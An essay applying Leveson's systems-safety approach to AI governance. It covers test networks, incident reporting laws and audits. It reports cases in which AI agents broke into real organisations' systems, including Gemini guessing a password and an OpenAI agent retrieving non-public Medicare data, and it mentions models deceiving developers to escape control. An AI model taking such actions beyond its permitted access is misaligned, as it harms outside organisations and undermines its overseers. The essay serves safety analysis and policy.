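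The cases Kroll and colleagues present support the first half of this argument better than the second. A single accident in which the components worked is enough to show that good components don't guarantee safety. But Kroll and colleagues chose the cases because they ended badly, so we can't tell from them how often a rushed company without effective critics avoids disaster, or how much a critic would help.

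Applied to AI, Leveson's work leads to seven lessons:

- Look for hazards in the whole system instead of only making the model more reliable.
- Explain an accident by the constraint that nobody enforced, and not just by the events before it.
- Judge safety by how well the controls work, not by failure rates.
- Make sure that designers, operators and users have compatible mental models of the system.
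- Resist adding abilities just because software makes it easy.
- Turn each safety constraint into requirements for both design and daily operation.
- Build an organisation that learns from trouble and does not punish people for reporting it.

The fifth is probably the hardest for companies that sell general-purpose AI, because customers pay for flexibility. An agent that can use any website needs no new engineering for the next task, but it can also reach many places its developers never meant it to go.

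### Can a model be a hazard in any setting?

Kroll and colleagues reject talk of risk "from AI" as such because they think risk arises when the parts of a system interact in a particular setting. They criticize writers, including Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, for treating AI as too new for ordinary safety methods. Researchers who worry about dangerous capabilities can reasonably reply that a model that could guide a beginner through making a biological weapon would be dangerous in a hospital, a bank or a university. Anyone who stole the model's learned weights could also run it without the people and rules that had surrounded it.

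Leveson's definition of a hazard supports this reply because it assumes worst-case surroundings. Theft is a reasonable worst case for something so easy to copy. The chemical at Bhopal was also dangerous in any plant. Leveson wanted a constraint that kept it cold, but Kletz, who reported on the batch reactor, was known for a simpler rule: "what you don't have, can't leak". Kroll and colleagues also prefer designs that remove a hazard to those that control it.

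So the two sides can agree on testing models. A test can show that a model is dangerous, for example if it gives reliable instructions for making a weapon, but passing a test doesn't show that the model will be safe in use. For a program that recommends insulin doses, most of the important questions are about the patient, the clinic and the pump.

### One contractor and four developers

In the summer of 2026, four AI developers disclosed that their models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests. All four had used Irregular, an independent testing company. Meta said Irregular had misconfigured the test and accidentally given its model access to the internet (Gold, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Irregular said the same problem had affected Anthropic's models.

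The tests were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models were told that everything they could reach was simulated. This was false, so the models treated real companies as part of the exercise. OpenAI's model attacked a real website that had the same name as an invented target. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, once by guessing a password.

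A developer controls such a test through its contract with Irregular, and Irregular controls it by setting up the network. Both needed to know whether the model could reach the outside world, but neither seems to have had a signal that showed this in time. Irregular told the developers in late July, about two months or more after Google's breaches. The four companies had separate safety teams, but because they shared a contractor, a single fault there could affect all their tests.

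An automatic check before each test could supply the missing signal. A program inside the test network would try to reach an outside address, and the test would start only if the attempt failed. STPA led to a similar check before each test of the jet flown by a neural network. A source told CNN that some tests need limited internet access, so the check would need a list of permitted addresses.

Hamit reports that Anthropic examined 141,006 test runs and found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations. A reviewer who read only a sample of the records would probably have missed these breaches. If they occurred in three runs, reading 1,000 runs at random would have given the reviewer about a 2% chance of seeing one of them.

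Anthropic disclosed its breaches on 30 July, and OpenAI and Meta followed within a week. Google confirmed its own on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported them. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google considered a public announcement unnecessary because its safety checks had worked and the model had stopped each time. It had told the three affected companies. But Google was judging the event by how one component behaved, when the hazard was a test network open to the internet. Earlier public disclosure could have given developers who use other contractors time to check their own test networks.

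### The Medicare breach

OpenAI's breach of an Australian government website had nothing to do with Irregular. During an internal test, OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on documents that a minister tabled in parliament in November. In Australian time, the delays were:

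| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the government | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 |
| From the email to closing the portal | 10 to 15 September | 5 |
| From the email to informing the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

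The longest delay was in detection. OpenAI had records of what its agent did, but its security team found the breach only when it reviewed billions of runs. Services Australia, the agency that operates Medicare, had not noticed it. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the company's email. During those months, the government had no working measuring channel except OpenAI, which had caused the breach.

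OpenAI then waited at least 29 days because it wanted to establish the facts. An early report is more likely to be wrong, but an earlier, less complete warning would have let both organisations investigate at the same time. Services Australia had server logs that OpenAI did not have, and it confirmed the weakness four days after its staff first saw the email. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned to share partial information sooner.

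The government's channels were slow too. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI sent its warning to a public mailbox for reporting security problems. Staff checked the mailbox once a day and found the email about 36 hours after it arrived. The agency classified the breach as low impact. Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it only on 19 September, after a minister's adviser pointed out that people would ask when the institute had known.

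### What companies must report

At the time, OpenAI had no clear duty to report the breach. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they could decide whether to report breaches and that they would welcome a law, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027 and to set up a regulator that can evaluate models and impose penalties. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) notes that the official review only recommended that the government "consider" mandatory reporting. The government did not publish the review's findings, so companies and agencies elsewhere can learn little from the review.

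Laws in Europe and the United States already go further, or soon will. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers "frontier" models, defined by the amount of computation used to train them. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that all developers of these models must report serious incidents, and those with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. Reports go to a new state office called DIGIT. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* compares the law with those of California and Illinois.

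| Law | Main commands to developers | Incident reports | Check from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce the risks of the most capable general-purpose models | To the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" | AI Office can evaluate models |
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish and maintain a safety framework | Within 15 days | Legal protection for whistleblowers |
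| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a framework, report on each new model | Within 72 hours | State research centre evaluates AI systems and helps review frameworks |
| Illinois SB 315, from early 2027 | Similar to California's | Similar to California's | Independent audits of compliance |

AI companies have also signed an accord with the White House, but it is voluntary, so the government can't use it to compel a report.

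The table leaves out the definition of an incident, which may matter more than the deadline. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), New York counts loss of control over a model or theft of its weights as an incident if it causes death or bodily injury. California's law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, if the deception shows a greater risk of catastrophe. As far as anyone knows, neither the Medicare breach nor the Irregular breaches injured anybody, so companies probably would not have had to report them under these laws. In Leveson's terms, the reports mostly cover losses, and regulators would hear little about hazards that happened to do no harm.

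The deadlines also start late. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that New York's 72 hours run from when the company determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has happened. Suppose the Medicare breach had counted as an incident and OpenAI had first learned of it on 12 August. Neither New York's limit nor California's 15-day limit would have affected the 54 days before then, so New York's would have shortened the 83-day wait only to 57 days, and California's only to 69.

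When a deadline starts only once a company knows about a problem, the company can benefit from not looking for one. OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day to review old records for misbehaviour by its agents. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, about the cost of two days of that review. Regulators could close this gap by also setting a deadline for examining the records of any agent that had access to the internet. New York does require large developers to summarise, every three months, the risks from their internal use of models, which covers the kind of work that led to the Medicare breach.

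The state will exempt incident reports from its public records law. This may make companies more candid, because competitors and lawyers won't be able to request the reports. It also means other developers will depend on DIGIT to warn them about a shared weakness, such as a misconfigured test network.

### Whose goals?

Unlike a thermostat, which has one goal set by someone else, a government has many goals, and the people it regulates help choose them. Critics can therefore object that calling a state a "controller" makes political conflict look like an engineering fault. For example, the House committee found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's specialists at Boeing's request. A diagram that showed only commands from the FAA to Boeing would omit Boeing's influence on the FAA.

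Similarly, the Medicare documents show that after learning of the breach, the head of cybersecurity at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. He may have wanted time to secure the portal, but Information Age also reports that staff worried about OpenAI announcing the breach before the government was ready. The government had to investigate the breach and was also one of the organisations it embarrassed.

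AI companies disagree about regulation. The Business Times reports that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed a reporting law in Australia, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta argued that companies could regulate themselves. Smaller AI companies fear that new rules will favour their larger rivals. A firm that supports regulation may want safety, an advantage over competitors, or both.

Leveson's model can accommodate some of this. It already includes conflicting commands as a cause of accidents, and an analyst can draw arrows for lobbying as well as for permits. But her definition of a loss, an outcome that people with a stake will not accept, doesn't specify who has a stake. Services Australia rated the breach as low impact because it found no sign that anyone had accessed patients' records, while the prime minister called the situation "obviously unacceptable". Both judgements make sense if the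 agency was counting harm to patients and the prime minister was also counting harm to public trust.

An analyst can reveal such conflicts by asking each organisation for its own list of losses before drawing the diagram, though choosing between the lists remains a political decision. The control model is useful for showing that a report is missing or late. To explain why nobody fixes the problem, the analyst also has to ask who would lose money, votes or a career if the report arrived on time.

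### Evidence that reporting and audits reduce harm

An increase in reports after a new law could mean that there are more incidents or that companies are reporting a larger share of them. To tell the difference, researchers need a measure that does not depend on the companies. A government could set up decoy websites with harmless files and a deliberate weakness, then record when an AI agent breaks in and how long its developer takes to report it. If one company's agents break into 20 decoys and the company reports only 12 of those break-ins, it is probably failing to report many real breaches too.

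Faster reporting is useful only if someone acts on it. For security breaches, the number of days a weakness stays open after an agent has used it would be a measure closer to harm than reporting speed. The Medicare portal stayed online for 88 days after the breach. If reporting laws work, weaknesses should stay open for fewer days, and fewer criminals should get in through them.

There is better evidence for audits in other industries. In California, safety inspectors choose some workplaces at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson reported in *Science* in 2012 that inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injury claims afterwards than similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. The random choice makes it unlikely that the inspected workplaces were safer to begin with.

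Who pays the auditor also matters. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. The result is directly relevant to Boeing's employees who checked designs for the FAA, and to how Illinois arranges its audits.

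Such trials are harder to run on AI developers because there are so few of them. Comparing states would not help much, since a company is likely to release the same model in New York and Texas. But each developer runs many tests, so a trial could compare test networks instead, and Irregular's would have been a good place to start. An auditor could choose at random which networks to inspect without warning. A separate team could later check all the networks for unintended internet access and compare the inspected ones with the rest.
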